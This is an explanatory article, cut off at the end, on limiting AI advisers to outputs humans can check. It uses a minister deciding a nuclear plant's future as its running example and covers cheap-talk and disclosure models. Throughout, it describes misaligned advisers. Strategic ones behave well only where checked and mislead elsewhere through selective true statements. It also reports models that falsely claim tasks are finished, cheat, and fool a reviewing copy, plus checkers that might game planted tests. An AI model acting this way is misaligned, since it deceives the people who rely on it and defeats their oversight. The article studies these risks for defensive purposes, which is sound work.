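# Restricting AI epistemic tools to outputs humans can verify

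## What the restriction is and why it is proposed

AI epistemic tools are AI systems that people use to form beliefs or inform decisions, rather than systems that act in the world themselves. Examples include a chatbot that answers a medical question and a model that estimates the probability of an election result. Restricting such tools to outputs that humans can verify is a proposed safeguard for when users do not know whose goals the system serves. Under the restriction, the tool may quote sources, lay out arguments whose steps someone can test, and give probabilities for events whose outcomes will later be known. It may not tell people what to do based on judgements they cannot check.

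People already rely a good deal on language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as curating the information people receive, often in place of a search engine, and as a frequent source of both personal and highly specialised advice. People also bring them subjective personal questions, whose answers are among the hardest to check. In a preregistered experiment for *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants sent more messages of this kind to an AI than to what they believed was a human. Participants who described AI in warmer terms sent more of them, but this correlation doesn't show whether the warmth caused them to ask more.

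Suppose an energy minister with an AI adviser must decide whether to keep an ageing nuclear plant open for ten more years. The adviser could quote the plant's inspection records, build a cost model that compares the extension with replacing the plant, forecast next winter's electricity demand, or answer "keep it open". The last of these is the most useful, if it is right, because it is the only one that answers her question.

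Whether it is right depends on the adviser. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the whole cabinet can consult the same system. A good adviser can therefore improve this decision, the one about power lines to the neighbouring country, and her colleague's decision about hospitals, while a bad one can do harm just as widely. When ministers have different human advisers, even bad ones, the advisers' mistakes partly cancel out, but the faults of a shared model affect every department at once.

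Dworczak and Smolin (2026) model this dependence formally. A decision-maker has some information of her own and hears from a better-informed adviser. With a known probability the adviser reports truthfully, and otherwise he can send any message he likes. They derive thresholds for that probability above which advice has strictly positive value to someone guarding against the worst case, and below which she gains nothing by asking. But nobody can tell the minister what the probability is.

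### Three ways for advice to go wrong

An honest but fallible adviser might misread a table of weld inspections without anything in its training having pushed the mistake in one direction or another. The usual remedies work fairly well here: the ministry can measure how often the system errs, put the question to a second system, or spot-check. No5's *what counsel cannot verify* (2026), an article from a barristers' chambers, points out a limit, which is that an average accuracy rate doesn't show a lawyer whether the output in front of her is one of the bad ones. But honest mistakes are no less likely in the outputs people check, so a random sample gives a fair picture of the rest.

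A pleasing adviser is one whose training rewarded answers that people liked or found convincing. If the minister hints that she wants to close the plant, it gives her a polished case for closing it. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* contrasts this with a doctor, who serves the patient's health and not strictly the patient's preferences. It also warns that AI developers have an incentive to train away whatever concerns their systems might voice about AI development. The answers can therefore be biased toward what the company wants as well as what flatters the user, and in both cases the bias is consistent but unplanned.

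A strategic AI adviser has a goal of its own and some idea of what the minister and her officials can check. It behaves impeccably on everything they can check and confines its misleading outputs to the rest, so a spotless record on checked answers is poor evidence about the unchecked ones. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes this case from that of tools that drift away from the truth without pursuing a goal.

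A misaligned adviser produces outputs that serve something other than its user's goals, either because flawed training taught it to please or because it has a strategy of its own. The restriction is meant to withstand both kinds, and the strategic adviser is the harder test. A check that works against an adviser that knows about it and tries to get round it will usually work against flattery too. But many measures that catch flattery, such as asking the question again with the opposite hint, would not catch an adviser that recognised the test. An honest but fallible adviser hardly needs so blunt a rule, because statistics and second opinions can deal with most of its errors, and blocking its recommendations would lose useful help.

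Nobody can currently promise the minister that her AI adviser is the honest kind. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay based mostly on heavy use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that skip the awkward parts of a task, report it as finished, and on very difficult work quite often cheat without making this clear. A second copy of the model, reviewing the work, sometimes believed the write-up even when told to look for that exact type of cheating. The trouble was worst on tasks that are hard to check. The author sees no coherent hidden goal or intentional sabotage, and suspects that training rewarded the appearance of success, which makes these models pleasing advisers rather than strategic ones. This is one person's experience on unusually difficult work, and Anthropic has since released newer models. The author also sees about a 70% chance that within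 a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer a leading obstacle, but thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work, such as deciding whether to extend the life of a nuclear plant. The developer's word does not settle the matter either, since, according to the essay, Anthropic's published safety reports on the two models would lead a reader to expect much better behaviour.

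### The rule

The restriction permits three kinds of output and withholds a fourth.

- Cited retrieval means answers made of statements tied to passages in identified sources that the reader can open. The minister's adviser reports that inspectors found cracks in two welds, and gives her the page of the inspection report where they describe them.
- A checkable argument is a proof, calculation, program or chain of reasons whose steps someone can test separately. A cost model of the ten extra years qualifies if her officials can see every formula and fuel price in it and rerun it with their own.
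- A resolvable forecast is a probability for an event whose outcome a stated rule will settle on a stated date. "80% that peak demand passes 60 gigawatts before 31 March, on the grid operator's published figures" is one, and "demand will be a challenge this winter" is not.
- An open-ended recommendation is advice on what to do that rests on judgements the user cannot check one by one. "Keep it open" contains a view on how to weigh a small chance of an accident against a cold winter, on how far to trust the plant's operator and on what the money could do elsewhere, and the minister sees none of them.

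The permitted outputs are supposed to be verifiable, meaning that a human can establish whether they are correct without trusting the system that produced them, and that checking them is worth the time and money it takes. The form of an output does not guarantee this. For example, a cost model with forty thousand lines of code is a checkable argument only for someone with the staff to check it.

The rule applies to particular outputs, not to whole systems or subjects. The same model may discuss the same plant with the minister at length, as long as she does the final weighing herself. This is quite different from a ban on AI in sensitive decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines for people in politics, also draws a different line. It calls for precautions whenever a chatbot's selection of material, framing or emphasis might influence the goal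 of a decision, whose interests count most, the account of causes and effects, the options considered, or how someone justifies a recommendation. Its example of a use that may not need these precautions is copying data from documents into a table, though it still calls for someone to verify the copying.

The quoted inspection records count as a sensitive output by that test, because quoting them meant choosing which records to quote. The restriction allows them. AlgorithmWatch is right that true statements can mislead, but its test counts as sensitive nearly everything a minister would want an adviser for. The test gives her a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help her identify which outputs she could still use if the adviser were working against her.

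### From oracles and tools to AI for epistemics

The idea that an AI that only answers questions is safer than one that acts predates chatbots. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined it in their 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*, where they use "Oracle AI" to mean a system that answers questions and takes no other action. They considered a superintelligent system with possibly flawed goals, and concluded that even restricting it to answering questions presents considerable challenges.

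Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as a better picture than the oracle. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky set it out at length in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that hoped to build safe superintelligence. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and lets the driver change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity given the data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user a summary of the calculation, including the likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky read discussions of oracles as describing either a hostile agent in a box or an agent carefully designed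 to want to be helpful. A tool would want nothing, so it would have no reason to trick anyone.

The main question was whether a very capable system could be a tool in this sense. Karnofsky quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because finding superintelligent answers among all the possible ones itself takes powerful optimisation. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that practically all existing software worked as a tool. That was a fair point about the software of 2012. If the account of the two Claude models is roughly right, it carries less weight for systems that developers train by rewarding outputs, because such a system can learn to make its work look good without anyone instructing it to.

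Here the restriction departs from tool AI. Karnofsky's safety came from the absence of wants, so his tool was free to recommend. The restriction assumes nothing about what is going on inside the system and relies on the check. (A route from Google Maps is a recommendation too, but the driver finds out within the hour whether it was a good one.)

An adviser that only answers questions can still change what it describes. Gwern lists the worry that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions, and *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) examines a related worry about an oracle that may only pick an answer from a list. If it picks "this stock will rise", investors may bid up the price and make the answer true. One remedy is to confine the oracle to questions whose answers do not depend on whether anyone knows them. A weaker condition is also enough: the best answer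 must be the same whether or not the oracle speaks. A forecast of next winter's peak demand comes close to meeting this condition, but a forecast of whether the plant's operator will stay solvent may not if its lenders read it.

These older proposals were mostly about containing a dangerous machine. Since 2024 a different group of writers has started from the benefits of using AI to help people reach accurate beliefs, which they call "AI for epistemics". In Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden expects AI to make careful investigation so easy that society could gather overwhelming evidence on questions where it now has little. Researchers can also control what an AI has seen, so they can test whether its methods work on questions it has not seen, which is hard to do with people. But he warns that AI may become far better than humans at persuasion, that people may have their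 assistants shield them from views they dislike, and that people lose a reason to reason well once AI can make all the decisions that matter.

His second statement of the case, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), emphasises catastrophe more than the first. Very few powerful people want an AI takeover or human extinction, so he thinks most of the risk comes from "unforced errors" by people who underestimate it. His own probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold well-calibrated beliefs about it, though he does not show how he derived that estimate. He also argues for starting early, because people with poor methods are badly placed to recognise better ones and may be more willing to trust a method before they learn that it contradicts them.

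In the first of these pieces, Finnveden makes a suggestion very close to the restriction, which is that a model could attach to each answer a long justification of how it got there. If the justification were solid enough, he writes, "it would be less important why the model chose to write it." Ideally a reader could check it at every point, though he grants that this may be infeasible. The second piece adds a test in which a team makes AI advisers as subtly misleading as it can, and researchers see whether people who take their advice on forecasts notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, he would assume that a scheming AI could mislead people too.

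Finnveden, however, wants much more from AI than checkable outputs. His list of useful subjects includes philosophy and policy, where there is often no known correct answer to check against. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, goes further and imagines every citizen and government listening to a trusted AI adviser, which would warn them against a runaway acceleration of AI progress if the danger were real. He admits that it might be too hard to validate whether such advice is wise. The restriction is roughly the part of this programme that someone can support without assuming that alignment succeeds.

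More cautious proposals build the checking into the tool. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes one system that traces any claim back through its citations to the original data, and another that scores public figures on whether their past predictions came true. *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* calls for AI reports designed from the start to make verification as easy as possible. It argues that the citation links chatbots already provide are tedious to open and investigate, and that readers probably very rarely do so.

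## What makes an output verifiable

Verifiability is a matter of degree, and it depends on the task, who is checking, and what the adviser supplies with the answer. The minister's officials can confirm in a minute that a page of the inspection report mentions two cracked welds. Confirming the total of a cost model might take them a week. They cannot confirm today, however long they work, whether the plant will run for ten more years without an accident.

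In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of finding it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. The claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli takes seconds to make but years to test. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier, for example by writing an answer key for a maths problem or a good set of tests for a program. The ministry could, for instance, collect the plant's actual costs for the past five years and require any cost model to reproduce them before anyone looks at its projections.

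Whether an output is verifiable also depends on who is checking it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a list of conditions from the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who studied when a group member with the right answer can convince the others. The group must share a language or a mathematical system, and must have enough information to settle the question. Members who could not have found the answer must know enough to recognise it. The member with the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A misaligned adviser may lack the motivation, but this does the minister little harm if she rejects anything it fails to demonstrate.

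### Checking the content, the process or the source

Someone deciding whether to accept an answer can examine the answer itself, examine how it came about, or rely on whoever gave it.

A content check examines the answer. For example, an official might open the inspection report at the cited page, or rerun the cost model with her own fuel prices. The check doesn't depend on the adviser's motives, so it works equally well whether or not the adviser is honest.

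A process check examines how the system arrived at the answer, such as which documents it searched, what steps it wrote down and how its developer trained it. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for building AI systems around such checks, especially for long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where people often can't wait for the outcome. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith wants to study how AIs behave on tasks where people can judge the output well, and use the results to predict how they will behave on tasks where people can't. He thinks this could be extremely powerful if researchers can rule out scheming, in which an AI deliberately distorts the evidence about its future behaviour. The minister doesn't know whether her AI adviser is scheming, so the process evidence she can use is mostly what the ministry collects for itself, such as a log on its own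 computers of every file the adviser opened.

A source check relies on the source's reputation or track record. The restriction means the minister can't use source checks for the adviser's own claims, but she still needs them for nearly everything the adviser quotes. The cited page shows that the inspectors reported two cracked welds, but she has to trust that they looked at the other welds carefully. The page also doesn't show that the adviser's conclusions from the report are correct. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that retrieval lets people verify what sources contain, but not how the AI reasons about them.

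### Why a faithful explanation is not the same as a check

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than whether the explanation lets someone check the answer.

An explanation can make an output verifiable without being faithful to how the output was produced, because a good justification can come afterwards. A mathematician may guess a theorem on a hunch and then prove it, and the proof is valid even though it doesn't record how she thought of the theorem. Faithfulness also isn't enough to make an output verifiable. A full list of the weights in a large linear model describes exactly how it reaches its predictions, but nobody could use the list to tell whether a given prediction is right. Fok and Weld also describe an AI that labels a film review positive and highlights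 the phrases that most influenced it, which are enthusiastic remarks about the special effects. The highlights may be faithful, but the label is wrong because the review ends by calling the film terrible.

Correct answers can also come with bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined models trained on valid step-by-step working for grade-school maths. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of their correct answers came with invalid working, though nothing in the training rewarded concealment. Models trained on partly scrambled working were nearly as accurate, and none of the working they wrote was valid. The experiments didn't measure whether the working was faithful, but they do show that an official who rejects every answer with invalid working will reject some correct ones. This is a drawback of the restriction, but it doesn't mislead her.

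Fok and Weld limit their point to single decisions. Over years of use, the minister would learn from faithful accounts where her adviser tends to fail. Such accounts would also expose a strategic adviser's plans, so a strategic adviser is unlikely to give them.

### The maze and the certificate

Explaining an AI's recommendations has mostly not helped people know when to overrule it, though researchers had hoped it would. Explanations often made people trust the AI more even when it was wrong. Fok and Weld theorize that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. They measure success by complementary performance, meaning the human and the AI together do better than either alone.

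In their main example, an AI is asked whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it draws the route, she can follow it to check that it crosses no walls. She accepts the routes that work and solves the other mazes herself, so together they can do better than either would alone, even when the AI is less accurate than she is.

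Computer scientists study a similar situation in a class of problems called NP. One of these problems is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Every known method of finding such a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. But given a colouring, anyone can check it by going through the links once. The colouring is a certificate for the answer "yes". A failed certificate doesn't show that the answer is "no", just as one illegal route doesn't show that the maze has no way out. The analogy with mazes is about human effort, since computers solve mazes quickly.

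The certificate also has to cover the whole claim. Suppose someone asks which of three exits has the shortest route. A line drawn to one exit shows only that someone can reach it. Fok and Weld expect that people would do well if the AI drew the shortest route to each exit, which is plausible for an honest AI. But a misaligned AI could draw a needlessly long route to the exit it didn't want chosen, and people checking the lines would still find that each one reaches its exit. "Keep the plant open" is a similar claim, because it means that no alternative is better.

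If checking is perfect, even a very bad adviser can only waste the user's time. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who classifies 80% of images correctly, and an AI that classifies only 10% correctly but whose correct answers she can always recognise. She accepts those and does the rest herself, so her accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. If she also accepted one in five of the AI's wrong answers, her accuracy would fall to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 68%, which is worse than the 80% she achieves alone. A strategic adviser would lower it further by choosing the wrong answers she was most likely to accept.

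### The evidence for the theory

Fok and Weld tabulate 29 entries from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 entries, 21 did not show it, and three were ambiguous because people also reached complementary performance when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

This split is unlikely to be luck, since five successes placed at random among the 29 entries would match the five verifiable ones only about once in 119,000 tries. But Fok and Weld sorted the entries themselves after the results were out, which weakens the evidence. They count written rationales about long documents as not allowing verification in one study, and interactive rationales on a similar task as allowing it in another. The tasks also differ. Many of the failures involve predictions, such as whether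 a defendant will reoffend, where probably no explanation could have settled the answer. So the table shows that the theory fits the older results, but not that giving people a checkable explanation made the difference.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this because it kept the task the same. It asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three passages that best matched the answer under a standard word-matching formula, and another saw a second AI's explanation of the answer.

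| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so an office that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem. The group with AI explanations accepted nearly every answer, and because most answers were right, their overall accuracy hid how many errors they accepted. They did worst on answers that summarised or listed several points, where people with the whole article were significantly more accurate. The participants were members of the public with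 little at stake, and professionals might be more careful.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written justification helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Nineteen students judged answers to competition maths problems correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the working. The study was too small to show that seeing the working made students less accurate, but it didn't help them much.

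AI raters, which agreed moderately well with the students, made the larger comparisons. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to give justifications that were among the least useful for checking, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing working. In one small model, a stage of training that favours preferred answers had a similar effect. Before this stage, seeing the working helped raters catch 72% of the errors they had missed when they saw only the answer, compared with 60% afterwards. One would expect this of an adviser that aims to please, and it suggests that better models won't automatically be easier to check.

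*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a rival account, in which explanations help when they add information the person lacks. In its re-analysis of an experiment on spotting deceptive text, three kinds of explanation all improved people's decisions. Improving decisions is a lower bar than complementary performance, so this result doesn't directly contradict Fok and Weld. The two accounts differ most when the adviser is misaligned, because new information that the minister can't check is only as reliable as the adviser who supplies it.

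### Is verification easier than generation?

Many people who work on AI alignment have the intuition that verifying work is easier than generating it. If so, people could safely hand over tasks they couldn't do themselves. Others think this intuition is badly wrong.

The intuition that checking is easier than solving comes largely from NP. Most computer scientists believe that finding a solution is harder than checking one for at least some NP problems, though nobody has proved it. Critics reply that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The intuition therefore supports only the modest claim that where checking is easy, it is easier than solving. This criticism seems right, and it leaves open whether deciding the future of a nuclear plant is a problem whose solutions are easy to check.

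Critics also offer a case where generating an output is easier than verifying it. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as a single line that prints a word, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Defenders answer that this compares writing one program of your choice with judging every possible program. Someone who receives a program they can't judge can ask for one that obviously stops, or for a proof. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Whoever did the multiplication can provide the factors.

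This stops working when somebody wants to deceive the checker. A program can look obviously correct while hiding a flaw, and the checker has to search all of it for something that needed only one good hiding place. Defenders concede that the flaw may be hard to find, but expect that confirming it will usually be easy once someone points it out. The critics' best response is that a user mostly needs to know that no flaws remain, which confirming one flaw after another never quite establishes. They add that the shortage of known flaws that people can't recognise even when shown them is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because people wouldn't notice them even if there were many.

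Some argue from ordinary purchases, since people buy chairs, software and legal advice that they couldn't produce, and it generally goes fine. Critics think it goes less well than it seems. A badly positioned desk gives its owner a sore neck hours later, but she doesn't connect the two, so the manufacturer has little reason to improve the desk. Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website works properly has the same problem, since a user can see whether the buttons work but not whether the site leaks her password. Defenders respond that their claim is comparative, and that even if the desk may have hidden faults, noticing them is still far easier than building a better desk. Critics reply that this doesn't help much when a single property is both essential and hard to check.

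The comparative claim is probably true of desks, but it doesn't establish whether people can check AI advice well enough to rely on it, which is what the minister needs to know.

The restriction requires much less than either side is arguing about. It assumes only that some useful outputs, not necessarily most, are easy to check and that the user can tell which. She may refuse the rest, so the adviser is responsible for fixing a baffling answer, and the defenders' advice to send it back becomes the rule. Several of the critics' examples support the restriction. They point out that nobody can write down, let alone run, a test for which fridge is best by the buyer's own long-term values, or a test for "keep it open".

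But refusal doesn't help with a property the user never thinks to check. A cost model can add up correctly and still omit the cost of storing spent fuel. The minister therefore has to refuse conclusions that go beyond what her officials checked, as well as outputs they couldn't check at all. Refusing also means losing some useful outputs, and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that any output humans can check would be powerful enough to matter.

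### Checking with another AI's help

When defenders say that someone could point out the flaw, they often mean another AI. Whether a check with its help still counts as human verification depends on what the second AI gives the human checker.

Suppose one AI system checks another's advice and reports that the cost model omits fuel storage, and that the storage contract is on page 40 of the plant's accounts. An official can look at the page and the model herself, so she doesn't need to trust either system. The checker has only saved her the search. If the checker reports "no errors found", she has nothing to look at and has to trust the checker instead of the adviser, so the output isn't verifiable in the sense that the restriction requires.

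Irons and colleagues' experiment illustrates the difference. The retrieved passages gave people something to read and judge, while the AI explanation came with a verdict. The instructions described the explanation as coming from a different AI that would check the answer, but the researchers had asked the model to justify whatever answer it received. It sometimes objected to the wrong ones anyway. A system trying to find errors should do better, but the experiment gives some idea of what a misaligned checker could achieve. People rated their trust in the model's explanations at 5.7 out of 7, the same as the other group's trust in the article.

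An official who can't judge the checker's verdict might ask a third AI to check the checker, but then she needs a reason to believe the third AI. Adding more AIs never ends this regress, so the chain must stop at something a human can confirm or something she has decided to trust. Experiments in which AIs debate or criticise each other's work before a human judge are attempts to stop it at something the human can confirm.

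More checkers can still reduce the risk if they don't all miss the same errors. Three independent checkers that each miss a fifth of the errors will all miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the three together still miss a fifth. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that evidence from AIs doing research will be correlated in this way, since they share weights, assumptions and methods. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that when a model checks itself by answering repeatedly, a mistake it consistently learned in training will turn up every time. Copies of a strategic adviser might share its goal as well as its mistakes.

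Zhu and colleagues made factual justifications more useful for checking by having a stronger model judge each claim and marking the doubtful ones in the text. This raised the justifications' score by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. But they treated the stronger model's judgements as correct, and AI raters produced the scores. The result is encouraging for someone who already trusts the stronger model, but the minister can't use it to decide whether to trust that model.

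It is uncertain how far assistance can extend human judgement. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how these techniques would let average crowdworkers evaluate new string theory research. In the same essay, he also worries about conceptual research, where he considers "humans think about it" a comparatively weak way to evaluate anything. Much of the minister's decision is conceptual.

The ministry could at least measure how reliable a "no errors found" result is by planting mistakes in old cost models and counting how many the checker reports. However, a strategic checker that recognised the planted mistakes could report only those.

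## How an adviser can mislead with true statements

An adviser can mislead the minister even if every statement it makes passes verification. Suppose it wants the plant to stay open. Inspectors have written twelve reports on the plant, and the adviser quotes the eleven that found nothing serious but doesn't mention the twelfth. An official who opens all eleven will find every quotation accurate. Misleading someone by choosing which true statements to show them is called selective disclosure.

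How well an adviser can mislead with true statements depends on what the minister can infer from the adviser's choices. Economists have two standard models of a biased adviser. In one, nobody can check what the adviser says. In the other, the adviser can withhold evidence but can't fake it, which is roughly an AI's position under the restriction.

### Advice that nobody can check

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model, in which a better-informed adviser sends a message to a decision-maker, whose choice then affects them both.

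Suppose the minister must decide how much to spend on the plant's upkeep, from nothing to a billion euros. The right amount, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the adviser knows it. If she spends a, her payoff is −(a − ω)², so she does best by spending exactly ω. The adviser's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², so it always wants her to spend b more than she should, and she knows b.

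Let b be 0.12, or 120 million euros. If she believed whatever figure the adviser named, the adviser would add 120 million to the truth. If she subtracted 120 million from every figure, it would add 240 million. She can rely on a vague enough message, but not on any exact figure.

Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at t. On hearing "low" she spends the midpoint of the low range, t/2, and on hearing "high" she spends (1 + t)/2. The adviser has no reason to lie if it likes these two amounts equally when ω is exactly t. That happens when its own ideal, t + 0.12, is halfway between them:

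(1 + 2t)/4 = t + 0.12, so t = 0.26.

The adviser can therefore credibly say only whether the right amount is below or above 260 million. She spends 130 million if told it is below and 630 million if told it is above.

It can't credibly say anything finer. The same reasoning requires each interval to be 4b longer than the one below it, so three intervals would have lengths of at least 0, 0.48 and 0.96, which add up to more than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, while a bias of 0.25 or more leaves only one, meaning the adviser can tell her nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that credible messages take this form of intervals under fairly general assumptions. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such intervals exist, and supplied a correct one.)

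Vague advice still helps her. Without it, she would spend 500 million and her average squared error would be 0.083. The two-way message reduces that error to 0.035. The vagueness also hurts the adviser, whose average loss would be 0.014 instead of 0.050 if it could prove the exact figure to her. So in this model, even a biased adviser would like its statements to be checkable.

All of this assumes that the minister knows the size and direction of the adviser's bias, but she doesn't know either for her AI.

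### Language models in the cheap-talk game

In the preprint *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the adviser in this game. Each time, they told the model the true value, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one message. They collected 39,569 messages from older models such as GPT-4o and newer "reasoning" models such as GPT-5.5, which work through a problem before they answer.

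The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing everything), the messages averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the best credible message in the theory would score 0.18. These averages leave out Llama 3.3, which broke the required format too often. The results were almost the same whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its payoff.

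Some of the models could produce the strategic message when prompted. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory allows, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have reproduced a textbook formula from their training data, since the game is famous.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the models had nothing to gain from being vague. The "minister" in the experiment was a statistical procedure that had learned from each model's messages how its figures related to the truth, so it could correct for the exaggeration. An adviser does better with such a reader by revealing everything. A real minister who hears "620 million" can subtract the 120 million only if she knows about it. The researchers also openly assigned the models their bias, and each model had a single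 number to report, so it couldn't choose which evidence to present. The experiment therefore tests how models behave when they are given a bias, and it's weak evidence about an adviser with a covert goal.

### Evidence that the adviser can withhold but not fake

Now suppose the adviser can prove what it says. The plant's reactor vessel has been tested for strength and scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The adviser wants the minister's estimate of the score to be as high as possible. It can show her the test certificate or say nothing, but it can't forge a certificate.

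If the adviser always kept quiet, the minister would guess 50, the average. But an adviser with any score above 50, such as 90, would do better to show its certificate. Silence would then mean a score below 50, so she should guess 25. Now an adviser with a 40 also prefers to show its certificate, and her guess after silence falls to 20 or lower. This continues until silence can only mean the lowest possible score. Economists call this argument unravelling, and it dates from the early 1980s. A biased adviser ends up disclosing everything, because the minister assumes the worst about anything it leaves out.

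This argument holds only under several conditions. Showing the evidence must have no downside for the adviser. The minister must know which way the adviser leans, since an adviser that wants the plant closed would hide good scores instead of bad ones. She must also think about what is missing, which is easy to forget with a full page of accurate quotations in front of her. If these conditions held in practice, the restriction would need little else, because anyone could take quotations from a hostile adviser and infer that whatever it left out would hurt its case.

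Above all, she must know what the adviser could have shown. Suppose that only half of all plants have had the strength test, and that the adviser can't prove that no test took place. Its silence may now be innocent. The adviser will show scores above some threshold t and hide the rest, and t settles where her estimate after silence equals t itself. Writing scores as fractions of 100:

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t) = t, so t ≈ 0.41.

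The first term in the numerator covers the untested plants, whose average strength is 50, and the second covers the hidden low scores. The adviser can now hide every score below 41, so she treats a vessel that scored 5 as though it had scored 41. Even if she is 90% sure there was a test, the adviser can hide scores below 24.

An AI that searches a ministry's archives creates this problem constantly. People use it partly because nobody else has read all the archives, so nobody knows what else it could have quoted.

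### Five studies out of twenty

The same problem arises when an adviser cites research. Suppose the minister is considering monthly weld inspections, and twenty independent studies have tested whether this policy prevents breakdowns. Each study has a 0.7 probability of supporting the policy if the policy works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Her adviser cites five supportive studies, all of them real, and describes each one correctly.

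What the five citations are worth depends entirely on how they reached her.

| How the five studies reached her | Chance if the policy works | Chance if it doesn't | What the five are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone drew five at random, and all five were supportive | 16.8% | 0.24% | 69 to 1 in favour |
| The adviser picked them, and does so whenever at least five exist | over 99.99% | 76% | 1.3 to 1 in favour |
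| They are the only supportive studies among the twenty | 0.004% | 18% | about 4,800 to 1 against |

If she started out 50% confident that the policy works, the random draw would raise her confidence to 99%, but the adviser's pick would raise it only to 57%. The pick is weaker evidence because, even if the policy is useless, six of the twenty studies will support it on average, so an adviser that wants to promote it can usually find five. If she also knew that the other fifteen studies went against the policy, all twenty together would be overwhelming evidence that it doesn't work.

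Even if the minister is 90% sure that her adviser drew the five studies at random, and gives only a 10% chance to its having picked them, the odds in favour of the policy are only about 3.2 to 1. A random draw seldom produces five supportive studies out of five, even when the policy works, while an adviser that picks can produce them nearly every time. A unanimous set is therefore evidence of picking. If she were 99% sure of the adviser's honesty, the odds would still be only 18 to 1.

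She could ask for more citations. Ten supportive studies out of twenty would be evidence of about 20 to 1 that the policy works, even if the adviser picked them, because a useless policy would have at least ten supportive studies less than 5% of the time. But this works only because she knows there are twenty studies. If there were a hundred, the adviser could almost always find ten supportive ones, whether or not the policy worked, and she would learn practically nothing from them.

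Real studies are not independent, and nobody knows their error rates this precisely, so the exact odds matter less than how far apart they are. No matter how carefully she checks the five citations, she can't learn from them which row of the table applies to her.

### Experiments on people

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested AI advisers with hidden goals on 233 people. The trial described a hypothetical person's needs and offered four options. One suited the person best, and the others were harmful, such as a suspiciously cheap product that buyers could only pre-order from its supplier, or a gadget that needed an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version of the model tried to help. One manipulative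 version earned points for steering people to a particular harmful option, and another had the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics.

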